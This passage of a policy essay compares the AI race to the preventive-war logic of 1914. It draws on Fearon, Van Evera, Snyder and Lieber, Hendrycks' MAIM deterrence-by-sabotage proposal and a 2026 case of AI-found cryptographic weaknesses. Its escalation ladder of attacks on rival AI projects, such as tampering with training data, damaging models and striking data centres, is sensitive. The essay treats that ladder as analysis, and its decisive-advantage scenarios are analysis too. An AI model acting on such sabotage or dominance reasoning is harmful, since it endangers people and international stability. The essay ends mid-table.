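If moving first won more than 80% of the time, attacking would be the better choice even against a rival certain to stay peaceful. *Preemptive War*, an online lesson from Game Theory 101, gives the general rule that a first-strike advantage rules out every bargain acceptable to both sides only if it outweighs the costs of war. Advantages that large are rare, but smaller ones still leave less room for a bargain and can contribute to wars that start for other reasons.

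Preemptive wars have historically been rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and judged only three to be preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Even in these cases, fear of an imminent attack was mixed with older hostility. Reiter thinks such wars are rare partly because a government that strikes first suffers politically, both at home and among its allies. The French and German governments were clearly worried about this in 1914.

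Reiter's count is reassuring about war but less informative about AI. It leaves out crises in which a government nearly attacked, and hostile acts short of war, such as sabotaging a laboratory. It also cannot include the more ordinary kind of moving first, in which a government or company releases a system before testing is finished.

### Better now than later

Apart from the railway timetables for mobilization, the generals in Berlin wanted war in 1914 because they expected Germany's military position to worsen. Moltke told the foreign secretary that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. In 1918 the former chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled the soldiers telling him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two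 years. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012) describes his policy as a calculated risk, taken out of fear of Russia's growing power. Russia's general mobilization helped make that policy fail.

If time was on Russia's side, though, Russia and France should have been happy to wait. In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why every great power on the continent regarded 1914 as a favourable moment for war, when a shift that hurts one side ought to help the other. On 30 July, for example, General Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August, after the war had begun, Poincaré feared that Germany would accept an American offer to mediate, because a peace without victory would leave Germany as strong as before.

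SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I* summarizes his argument that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each government's view of the military balance. France is the clearest case, because it could be sure of Russian help in a war over Serbia but perhaps not in a war over a quarrel of its own. Castelnau thought the army would be better prepared in a year, but he told his government that the moment was ideal because the alliance might never again be so firm.

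Some scholars doubt that the governments were so alike. Jack Levy disputed Snyder's argument in their exchange, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy, 2015). Dale Copeland, a contributor to Jervis and colleagues, argues that France and Russia mobilized because they expected war within days, while Germany alone wanted to fight before it declined. Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would turn hostile. If Schuker is right, the precedent is more worrying, because a government can talk itself into a preventive war by projecting a rival's strength a few years ahead and assuming the worst about how the rival will use it.

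James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explained in 1995 why even a sensible government might do this. War destroys things, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But a rising power cannot bind itself to keep the settlement once it is stronger. Fearon called this a *commitment problem*.

Using the earlier numbers and ignoring any advantage from striking first, a government with a 60% chance of winning a war today and a 40% chance in three years would value war at 0.3 now and 0.1 then. In three years, its rival could therefore force it to accept a settlement worth only slightly more than 0.1. A government that expects this and cares about the long run may prefer to fight now. Both sides would be better off if the rival kept today's even split permanently, but nobody can make the rival's future leaders honor a promise to do so.

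A hotline would not have solved this problem, because nobody could have told the Kaiser on 30 July what Russia would do in 1917.

### Four possible equivalents in AI

Building data centres puts less pressure on a rival to move first than mobilization did in 1914. Like mobilization, it commits enormous resources, satellites can see it, and a rival may feel forced to match it. But the builder has no reason to attack within days of starting, and construction takes long enough for the rival to think. Most of the buildings also serve paying customers, and American companies would want many of them even if China did not exist. Comparing Huawei's Horinger campus with the largest American site gives a Chinese official good reason to worry about the next decade, but little reason to do anything drastic this month.

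*The Manhattan Project proposal* is a closer match. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in wartime secrecy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that anyone could build AGI the same way. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They imagine a compound in the American desert, full of chips the government has directed there and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily find it, and the three do not believe China would wait quietly for it to succeed.

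*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, which would contradict the assumptions; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely given its size; or if China thought it could win the race itself, which would mean that the United States might lose.

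The argument works well against people who hold both assumptions, but it does not show that either government holds them. If AI makes armies stronger only gradually, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge it might, rivals would have time to keep up and much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also wrote in December 2024 that the commission's proposal had not yet had much influence on American policy. Rendall and colleagues, writing nearly two years later, cite the proposal as a sign of how Americans talk about a race. Announcing such a programme would be a far stronger sign of pressure to move first than recommending one.

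*AI that automates AI research* could turn a small lead into a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who believed this would accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of the technology rather than fall behind.

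Leaders could therefore treat the forecast arrival of such systems as the date after which it would be too late to act, as the German generals treated 1917. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work people do on computers. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI may already be visible, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

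The commitment problem is severe. An American president might sincerely promise that the first country with superintelligence would never use it to dominate China, but that promise would not bind the next president. Some Americans have also publicly said the opposite. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which said that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He presumably meant to reassure readers in democracies, but officials in Beijing can also read the essay.

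*Taiwan's chip plants* are the most dangerous of the four, because the two governments already have a dispute there that could lead to war. The island, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. American export controls may add to the danger, because they reduce what China would lose if the plants stopped working, while American developers would lose their main supply. If China's government expected AI to decide the balance of power, it might then see a blockade as a way to slow its rival. Moving production to the United States would reduce what China could gain from a blockade, but it would also give China a limited time to act before the new plants opened.

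This is still only a possible line of reasoning. A war over Taiwan would put China's whole economy at risk, and China's claim to the island is much older than the AI rivalry. Rendall and colleagues argue only that an AI race would raise the chance of a crisis there turning into a war.

Washington's chip controls are the clearest case of preventive thinking so far, though a peaceful one. They are meant to limit what China will be able to do later, and they do not depend on any belief that China is about to attack. American officials have repeatedly said that they must preserve their lead, so the preventive half of the test is met at least in part. There is much less evidence of preemption, the other half. As far as outsiders can tell, neither government has attacked the other's AI programme or started a crash programme because it expected its rival to act first.

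### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the temptation to attack a rival's AI programme could itself keep the peace. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if a state tries to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that no state will try because all of them know this. The researchers believe the great powers are already in this situation, and that governments mainly have to recognize it.

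They describe the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre or the power plant.
5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

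To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to say clearly which acts belong on which rung. They would put large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacked a site that only ran a chatbot. States would also agree not to protect their most dangerous projects too well, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Building underground would be hard anyway, since they estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

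The proposal accounts for the preventive motive, which many plans for AI do not, and it could start without a treaty. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on the most important point, the size of the loss. A state that launched a nuclear war would probably lose its cities, whereas one whose training run failed would lose money and some months of work, and could try again. In *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, Reiter (2006) found that attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes generally did not delay the spread of such weapons. If sabotage does no better against AI, the threat of it will not deter a determined government for long.

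*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 reply by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, raises related doubts. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, set out changes the scheme would need to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. One condition is a line that both sides can recognize. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A government might therefore attack a commercial laboratory on suspicion, or wait for certainty and act too late.

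Sabotage could add to the pressure to move first if it involves smaller losses than war. In the calculation above, attacking first at 60% odds was worth 0.3 because the losses from war were 0.3. If a covert operation offered the same odds with losses of only 0.05, it would be worth 0.55, which is better than peace. The attacker would gain even if its rival had no hostile plans. Karl Mueller of RAND argues similarly, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that showing an attacker it will probably fail does little to deter it if it loses almost nothing by trying. Threats of retaliation are not much more effective, because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible.

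The victim may not know that anyone attacked it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable and often go wrong, which gives a saboteur good cover. This also means that an innocent failure can look like sabotage. James Fearon warns in the RAND collection that each side may be unable to tell an enemy's intrusion from a fault in its own systems. He thinks this could make both sides slightly more cautious about starting a war, because neither could rely on those systems. But in a regime that depended on sabotage, if a cooling pump burnt out at a tense moment, its owner might assume it had been attacked and retaliate.

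RAND's researchers generally treat a preventive attack on an AI programme as possible but far from certain. Mueller argues that leaders would need a strong motive and would have to believe that force was a good way to act on it. China's leaders might not meet either condition. They could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they could, and expect to put it to better use. Espionage would help this strategy, but an attack would spoil it. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system that belonged to a private laboratory.

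Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups. A state can protect its programme by hiding it, hardening it or spreading it over many sites. It can also threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive, such as openness or a share of the technology. MAIM conflicts with the protective measures because it requires both sides to stay vulnerable. Few governments would knowingly leave their most valuable project open to attack because doing so was safer in theory, and a government that did protect its project would appear to its rival to be preparing to break out.

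### What happened when people played it out

Role-playing exercises let people act out the AI rivalry, which can't be rerun to see how often it ends badly. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox developed one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, to explore how AI might change the world. Players form teams that represent governments and AI companies. They decide which technologies to develop and which policies to pursue, negotiate with other teams, and try to keep some of their plans secret. Facilitators decide the consequences of these choices and introduce new events.

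*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by the three developers and Alexander Saeri, draws on 43 games that facilitators ran over four years. Races between the teams were destabilizing, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements, but these did not always hold. A team could not keep its lead without the cybersecurity to protect its work. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

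These results are useful mainly as a list of things that can go wrong. They come from the facilitators' experience, with no comparison group, and the rules were written by people who already worried about AI races. A game that makes advanced AI dangerous will reward teams that cooperate over it. Players also know that the session will end in a few hours and that nobody will vote them out of office. The games therefore cannot show how likely a real race is to end in conflict. Still, players reached agreements more easily than they built the trust needed to keep them. This matters because people who design treaties tend to put most of their effort into the text.

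### Where the comparison with mobilization fails

In 1914 a few days seemed decisive. Building a data centre takes months or years, and rivals can watch it happen. Automated research would shorten this time, but even a tenfold speed-up would give governments months to respond. Military AI is a partial exception. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) worries that armies will hand more decisions to machines to keep up with each other, until fighting moves too quickly for people to control. He compares this to automated trading, which has caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can pause trading, but nobody has the authority to pause fighting between two armies.

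Moltke believed that stopping the German mobilization halfway would leave the army in chaos. A developer, by contrast, can pause a training run, keep the partly trained model and resume later, so a government that stops first gives up less than Germany would have. Other steps are much harder to undo. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a spy has stolen them, nobody can get every copy back.

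Nuclear weapons reduce the pressure to move first. The governments of 1914 could imagine winning, but the United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, whatever happens to their data centres. In the calculation above, raising the damage from war from 0.3 to 2 makes even a victory far worse than losing everything in peacetime. If a government has a 75% chance of winning when it strikes first and a 25% chance when it is struck first, it should then attack only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival is about to strike, up from 9%. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not change this, because even a state with a huge technological lead could not safely invade a nuclear power.

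Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They agree that it is hard to imagine either country starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. They add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. But that protection will weaken as AI improves, and in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think one side might take a similar risk if the other's AI was visibly improving itself.

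Scharre argues that AI competition is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires military spending on both sides to grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal rate of 4–5%. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. One estimate put American spending on military AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of the defence budget. Total investment in AI has grown enormously since then, but most of that money is private and does not buy weapons. The definition may matter less than it seems, because Scharre himself thinks that military AI has created a security dilemma, and a government can feel pressure to move first without spending unusual sums.

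His main worry is that armed forces which believe they are in a race will cut corners on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. That deadline came from a budget, not a foreign rival, so a rushed AI release does not by itself show that fear of China, or of anyone else, caused the rush.

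## Checking for the belief that attack beats defence

The pressure to move first depends on how much an attack can achieve. A government whose defences would hold can safely wait, even if it expects the worst of its rival. In 1914 the defences in the west held after the first few weeks, yet every great power on the continent had planned to attack. Since the 1980s scholars have disagreed about whether the generals were deluded, self-interested or fairly rational. Each answer suggests a different view of the people who now expect AI to give its first owner control over everyone else.

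### The cult of the offensive

Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all helped defenders in the decades before 1914. Several wars had shown this, including the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argued that Europe's soldiers and politicians largely ignored the evidence and came to believe that attackers would win quickly. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared in 1912 that his army no longer knew any law but the offensive.

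Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, offered a mathematical proof that better guns favoured the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000, and everyone fires once a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone can fire ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000. But Foch should have counted men hit, not bullets fired. Suppose one bullet in 1,000 hits a defender in a trench, and one in 100 hits an attacker in the open. The attackers then hit two men a minute and lose ten. With the faster guns, they hit 20 and lose 100, so their attack collapses sooner.

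Other writers were more careful. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a popular German military author, admitted that defence was the stronger way to fight a battle, but still thought attack was the better way to conduct a war. Many Germans also expected weaker countries to side with whoever looked strongest. Moltke hoped Belgium would come to terms once it understood the danger, but Belgium fought.

Van Evera derives five dangers from a belief in the offensive, and finds each of them in 1914:

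1. Governments adopt more aggressive foreign policies, because expansion looks both cheap and necessary for safety. Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant trees on his estate, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway.
2. Moving first looks more valuable. Joffre warned the French cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost ten to twelve miles of territory.
3. Changes in relative strength look more threatening, which encourages preventive war. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years. Germany would have had less to fear from this if it had trusted its own defences.
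4. Diplomacy becomes more reckless. Governments present each other with accomplished facts because the possible gains seem to justify the risk. Vienna and Berlin hid their plans so well that British leaders did not realize they faced a crisis until 23 July.
5. Governments keep more secrets. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently thought that Russia could mobilize without Germany finding out at once. On the morning of mobilization, the German ambassador is said to have stunned his ministry by arriving with one of the red posters that announced it.

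These dangers made each other worse. Van Evera argues that the statesmen of 1914 blundered so often because secrecy made it hard to get the facts and haste left little time to correct mistakes. He thinks that if they had understood the power of the defence, Germany could have let Russia finish its build-up, and the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have stayed minor.

His evidence is better for some of these dangers than for others. He quotes dozens of people who praised the offensive, but admits that many of the Germans among them were hawks. He has to infer most motives for mobilizing from circumstances, and concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". Governments usually detected secret mobilization within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so by his estimate nobody could gain more than two to four days by mobilizing first.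 His thesis is also hard to refute, because he argues that the cult would have encouraged an ambitious German government and hurried a frightened one, and so was a central cause whatever Germany wanted.

The general theory behind this account is that an advantage for attackers makes war more likely, partly because even states that don't want a neighbour's territory may attack out of fear. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) notes that a large literature holds this view. But much of the theory's appeal still comes from the example of 1914, and James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) points out that efforts to test the theory have lagged behind efforts to extend it.

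### Why general staffs preferred to attack

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, argued that offensive plans served the interests of armies as organizations, which could explain why professional soldiers planned to attack even if the evidence favoured defence. Promising short, decisive wars brought armies prestige and money. Staff officers also liked offensive plans because an attacker can plan in detail, while a defender has to improvise. An offensive strategy left little for diplomats and politicians to do once a war began. These preferences had most influence where civilians had lost control of the army or where civilians and the military distrusted each other.

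In Germany, civilians hardly examined the war plan. The elder Moltke, uncle of the general who led the staff in 1914, had proposed a defensive plan that divided forces between east and west, but after 1891 the staff refused to consider it. In 1912 Austria-Hungary complained that the German plan left it to face Russia almost alone. The staff responded with a war game in which Germany attacked Russia first and the French overran Alsace-Lorraine. To get this result, it added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French force and made the German defence unrealistically small. Earlier games had shown that even a modest German force could hold off the French.

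In France the argument over attack and defence was really about conscription. The republican government wanted shorter military service, and everyone agreed that short-service conscripts were fit only for defence. Officers who wanted longer service therefore had a reason to insist that France must attack. In 1911 they helped remove General Michel, who had proposed a defensive line along the Belgian border manned partly by reservists. His successor, Joffre, got three-year service in 1913.

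One powerful group of Russian officers wanted to attack Germany, and another wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian could choose between them, so Russia planned both offensives and had too few troops for either.

Snyder is less convinced than Van Evera that a short lead seemed decisive. He notes that the armies gathered their troops well behind the frontier to protect them from surprise, and did not all rush to mobilize when Vienna issued its ultimatum. He thinks Russia hurried mainly because it feared that Germany would crush France first. If he is right, the railway timetables mattered less than the belief that an ally could collapse within weeks.

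When an agency or company says that the first to reach some AI capability will win everything, his account also suggests asking whether that belief increases its budget or frees it from supervision. A self-interested claim may still be true, but people outside the organization should check it, as German civilians failed to do.

### Two objections, and what survives them

Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, replied that the great powers had good political reasons for their offensive plans. Russia could protect Serbia only by attacking Austria-Hungary, France could help Russia only by attacking Germany, and Germany could help Austria-Hungary only by attacking Russia. An army limited to defence could have protected its own country but not its allies. In 1938 and 1939, France's defensive strategy left it unable to help its allies in eastern Europe against Hitler.

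Sagan also thinks Van Evera exaggerates how hopeless the offensive was. The German army came close to taking Paris in September 1914, and Sagan blames its failure mainly on Moltke's decision to send troops to Alsace-Lorraine. Snyder gives more weight to weaknesses that the planners already knew about, including poor supply lines, too few troops and the French ability to shift forces by rail. Sagan and Snyder agree that defence was easier than attack, but Sagan argues that this advantage varied with place and circumstance, and that a strong enough force could still take a well-defended position.

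He accepts that defensive plans in every capital would probably have stopped the crisis from spreading, but they would also have made promises to allies less believable. The United States faces a similar trade-off today. An American ability to disable Chinese missiles or networks might look to Beijing like preparation for aggression, even if Washington wanted it mainly to defend Taiwan.

Keir Lieber's objection is more damaging. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, argued that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open", wanting to dominate the continent and knowing that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. He relied partly on documents found in East German archives after 1990 and on the historian Stig Förster's work. According to Lieber, senior officers thought that if they did not win quickly they would face years of attrition. Moltke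 decided not to invade the Netherlands partly because Germany would need a neutral neighbour to trade through, and he would have had little reason to worry about that if he had expected to win in six weeks. Some of the officers who best understood how long the war might last were also among the keenest to start it.

Other work supports much of this. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, General Schlieffen believed Germany could beat France within weeks, but his successor, Moltke, came to expect a long war whatever plan he used. *The Ambivalence of Learning* describes officers who worried about their declining prestige and kept calling for war, although a sober assessment pointed to disaster. In *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, Mombauer uses newly found sources to argue that German leaders knowingly risked war.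 But she thinks they did so because their country's position was worsening, a more defensive motive than the one Lieber gives them.

Snyder answered Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008), a debate about defensive realism, the school of thought that explains many wars by states' search for security. Snyder had already answered part of Lieber's objection in his 1984 account, in which the German planners knew their plan's defects. They listed the defects in early drafts, dropped them from later ones without solving them, and kept the plan because they thought the alternatives were worse. A general can therefore expect a long war and still gamble on a quick victory. In the 2014 article that Levy disputed, Snyder used the July 1914 crisis to show the limits of theories in which governments bargain rationally.

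Van Evera's claim that Europe's leaders expected an easy victory does not fit the German general staff well. It fits better for the Kaiser, who told departing troops they would be home before the leaves fell, and for many civilians and French officers. The war plans still matter because they required Germany to attack Liège at once, whether Moltke was confident or fearful.

Lieber's evidence is a reason not to rely too much on better information to prevent a conflict over AI. Some German officers had a realistic idea of the war they were asking for and still preferred it to waiting. A government that expected to fall permanently behind in AI might likewise gamble on an attack that it thought would probably fail.

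### What people believe about AI

The AI version of the cult of the offensive is the claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He imagined better sensors finding a rival's submarines, and swarms of tiny drones disabling its nuclear weapons before it could use them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, compare a state with the only superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs.

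Such claims are common in Washington's policy debates. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that discussions of AI and national security routinely begin by comparing AI to the nuclear revolution. He quotes a 2025 report in which Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security expects AI to change warfare "even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons".

American officials have said similar things more briefly. Trump's slogan was that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent said there would be no day after tomorrow if China won. Neither explained how the winner would defeat a nuclear power. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the more modest claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A government can believe that without thinking that anyone could disarm China.

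Policy is better evidence than slogans, and it points to the modest belief. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good would be unlikely to license sales of H200 chips to its main rival. No public American budget or doctrine makes sense only if the leader in AI can disable or dominate everyone else. The closest example, the new Manhattan Project, is still a proposal. China's tolerance of open-weight releases suggests even less faith in a single decisive breakthrough. The belief in such a breakthrough is widespread among people who write about AI strategy, but there is little sign that it governs either country's policy, though secret plans could show otherwise.

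The belief that attack beats defence could be dangerous even if only the leader's rivals held it. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, shares Mueller's worry that a state might strike first because it feared for its nuclear deterrent.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon argues that no technological lead would make it safe to invade a nuclear power, whether the AI involved is a current model, a superintelligence or anything in between. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either to destroy all its rival's weapons in a first strike or to have an almost perfect defence against those that remained, and he thinks neither is likely.

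A first strike has to succeed against many different targets at nearly the same moment, including submarines, lorries that carry missiles, aircraft and buried stores. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it destroys them all only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With a 99.9% chance for each, it still fails about one time in ten, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. The attacker cannot rehearse the strike under real conditions, so it would have little reason to trust its estimates of these chances.

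The defender can make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, moving weapons at random, or relying on delivery systems that missile defences cannot stop, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

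The chances in the calculation might not be independent, however, because an attacker who broke into the system that sends launch orders might disable many weapons at once. Fearon answers that states can keep these systems off the internet and isolate them more strictly than they do now. He also expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

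He concludes that conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country that grew enormously rich through AI would face the same problem with any nuclear-armed rival.

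His argument is persuasive about conquest but less reassuring about crises. He admits that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed until the other side adapted. He does not expect this advantage to prompt a carefully planned strike. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other might be tempted to strike first.

AI could also matter in fights over limited territory. Fearon thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that once several countries had the technology, it would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. The machine gun had a similar effect in 1914. But defenders would need time to build dispersed defences.

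### Attack and defence in computer networks

AI can now find many of the software flaws through which intruders usually enter computer networks. This helps both attackers who want to use the flaws and defenders who want to fix them. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) uses models to suggest that growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

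They find the same pattern in ground invasions. If each side has only a few soldiers, the defenders cannot cover a long border, and a slightly larger attacking force can find a gap. Once the defenders can cover the whole border, extra troops on both sides help the defenders more than the attackers. The Western Front became very hard to outflank in late 1914, when the trenches reached from Switzerland to the sea.

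As a simplified example, suppose a software program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws it has found that the defender has not fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
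| 90% | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 4.1 |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then help the defender. The right-hand column is more realistic, because hospitals, power companies and armies often keep old software for years. In that column, the attacker still has about four ways in even with near-perfect tools. Beyond a certain point, the defender gains more from installing repairs promptly than from finding more flaws.

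The example also assumes that both sides get the tools at the same time. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, considers the first mover's advantage in cyber operations significant but perishable. A country that gets much better tools first can find flaws that nobody else knows about. But each attack risks revealing the flaw it uses, and the victim can then repair it or use it against others. Fearon adds that if only one side could find every intrusion in its own systems and disable the enemy's command networks, this could greatly help its conventional forces, at least in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic.

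A fading advantage creates the same urgency as the German generals' fear in 1914 that Russia would be too strong to defeat by 1917. A government that expected to lose its tools next month might feel that it had to use them now.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A recent case in cryptography may show attackers gaining for a time. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had put it into use, so defenders lost no secrets.

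On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers by an internal Claude model, on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems, so the research helped both attack and defence. The attack solves certain lattice problems on a quantum computer in far fewer steps than experts had expected. But an expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that it does not break the main American standards. Although the panel expected the attack to improve, it advised organizations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

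There were also unpublished findings about cryptography already in use. In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the unpublished findings were separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

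Outsiders cannot judge how serious the unpublished weaknesses are. If they can be exploited, whoever knows about them has an advantage until everyone else changes their systems, which can take large organizations years. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them later. Switching to a better encryption method protects only new messages, so the damage may be permanent even if the attacker's access is temporary.

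The response could also alarm Beijing. The American agencies have a good defensive reason to keep the findings secret until people have replaced the weak systems. But the NSA also spies on foreign governments, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that it wanted to use the weaknesses first. Such secrecy is the fifth danger on Van Evera's list. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

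The findings also test Fearon's suggestion that countries could protect their nuclear communications by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. AI has made it riskier to rely on encryption that depends on mathematical problems staying hard. But no mathematical discovery can break a message enciphered with truly random codes that the sender and receiver keep secret and use only once. A careful nuclear power could therefore protect short launch orders even if ordinary encryption failed, although most governments could not run all their communications this way.

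### Judging a claimed first-mover advantage

Van Evera lists three things that determine how much a state gains by moving first: how secretly it can act, how much acting first would change the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would let it take or hold. If any of these is close to zero, there is little reason to go first. Applying his test to AI means asking whether an advantage is large, lasting and usable.

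The size of an advantage depends on the goal. Reading a rival's messages may help enormously in a negotiation but do little to win a war. The goal also determines how much failure an attacker can tolerate. A spy who gets into only half of a ministry's computers has still done very well, but a country that destroys only half of a rival's nuclear weapons exposes itself to catastrophic retaliation from the rest.

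Analysts can judge whether an advantage will last long enough by comparing the time a rival needs to notice and respond with the time the owner needs to put it to use. If a rival can catch up in nine months and building the new weapons takes eighteen, the advantage will be gone before the weapons are ready. A cyber tool that is ready in two weeks could be useful for most of those nine months. Published Chinese models are about three months behind American ones, which leaves time for cyber operations but very little for weapons that need new factories. The lead in chips is larger and should last longer.

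Whether an advantage is usable depends on whether its owner can test it, whether using it once reveals it, and how the victim can still retaliate. Using it should also achieve a political aim.

| Claimed advantage | Large? | Lasting? | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
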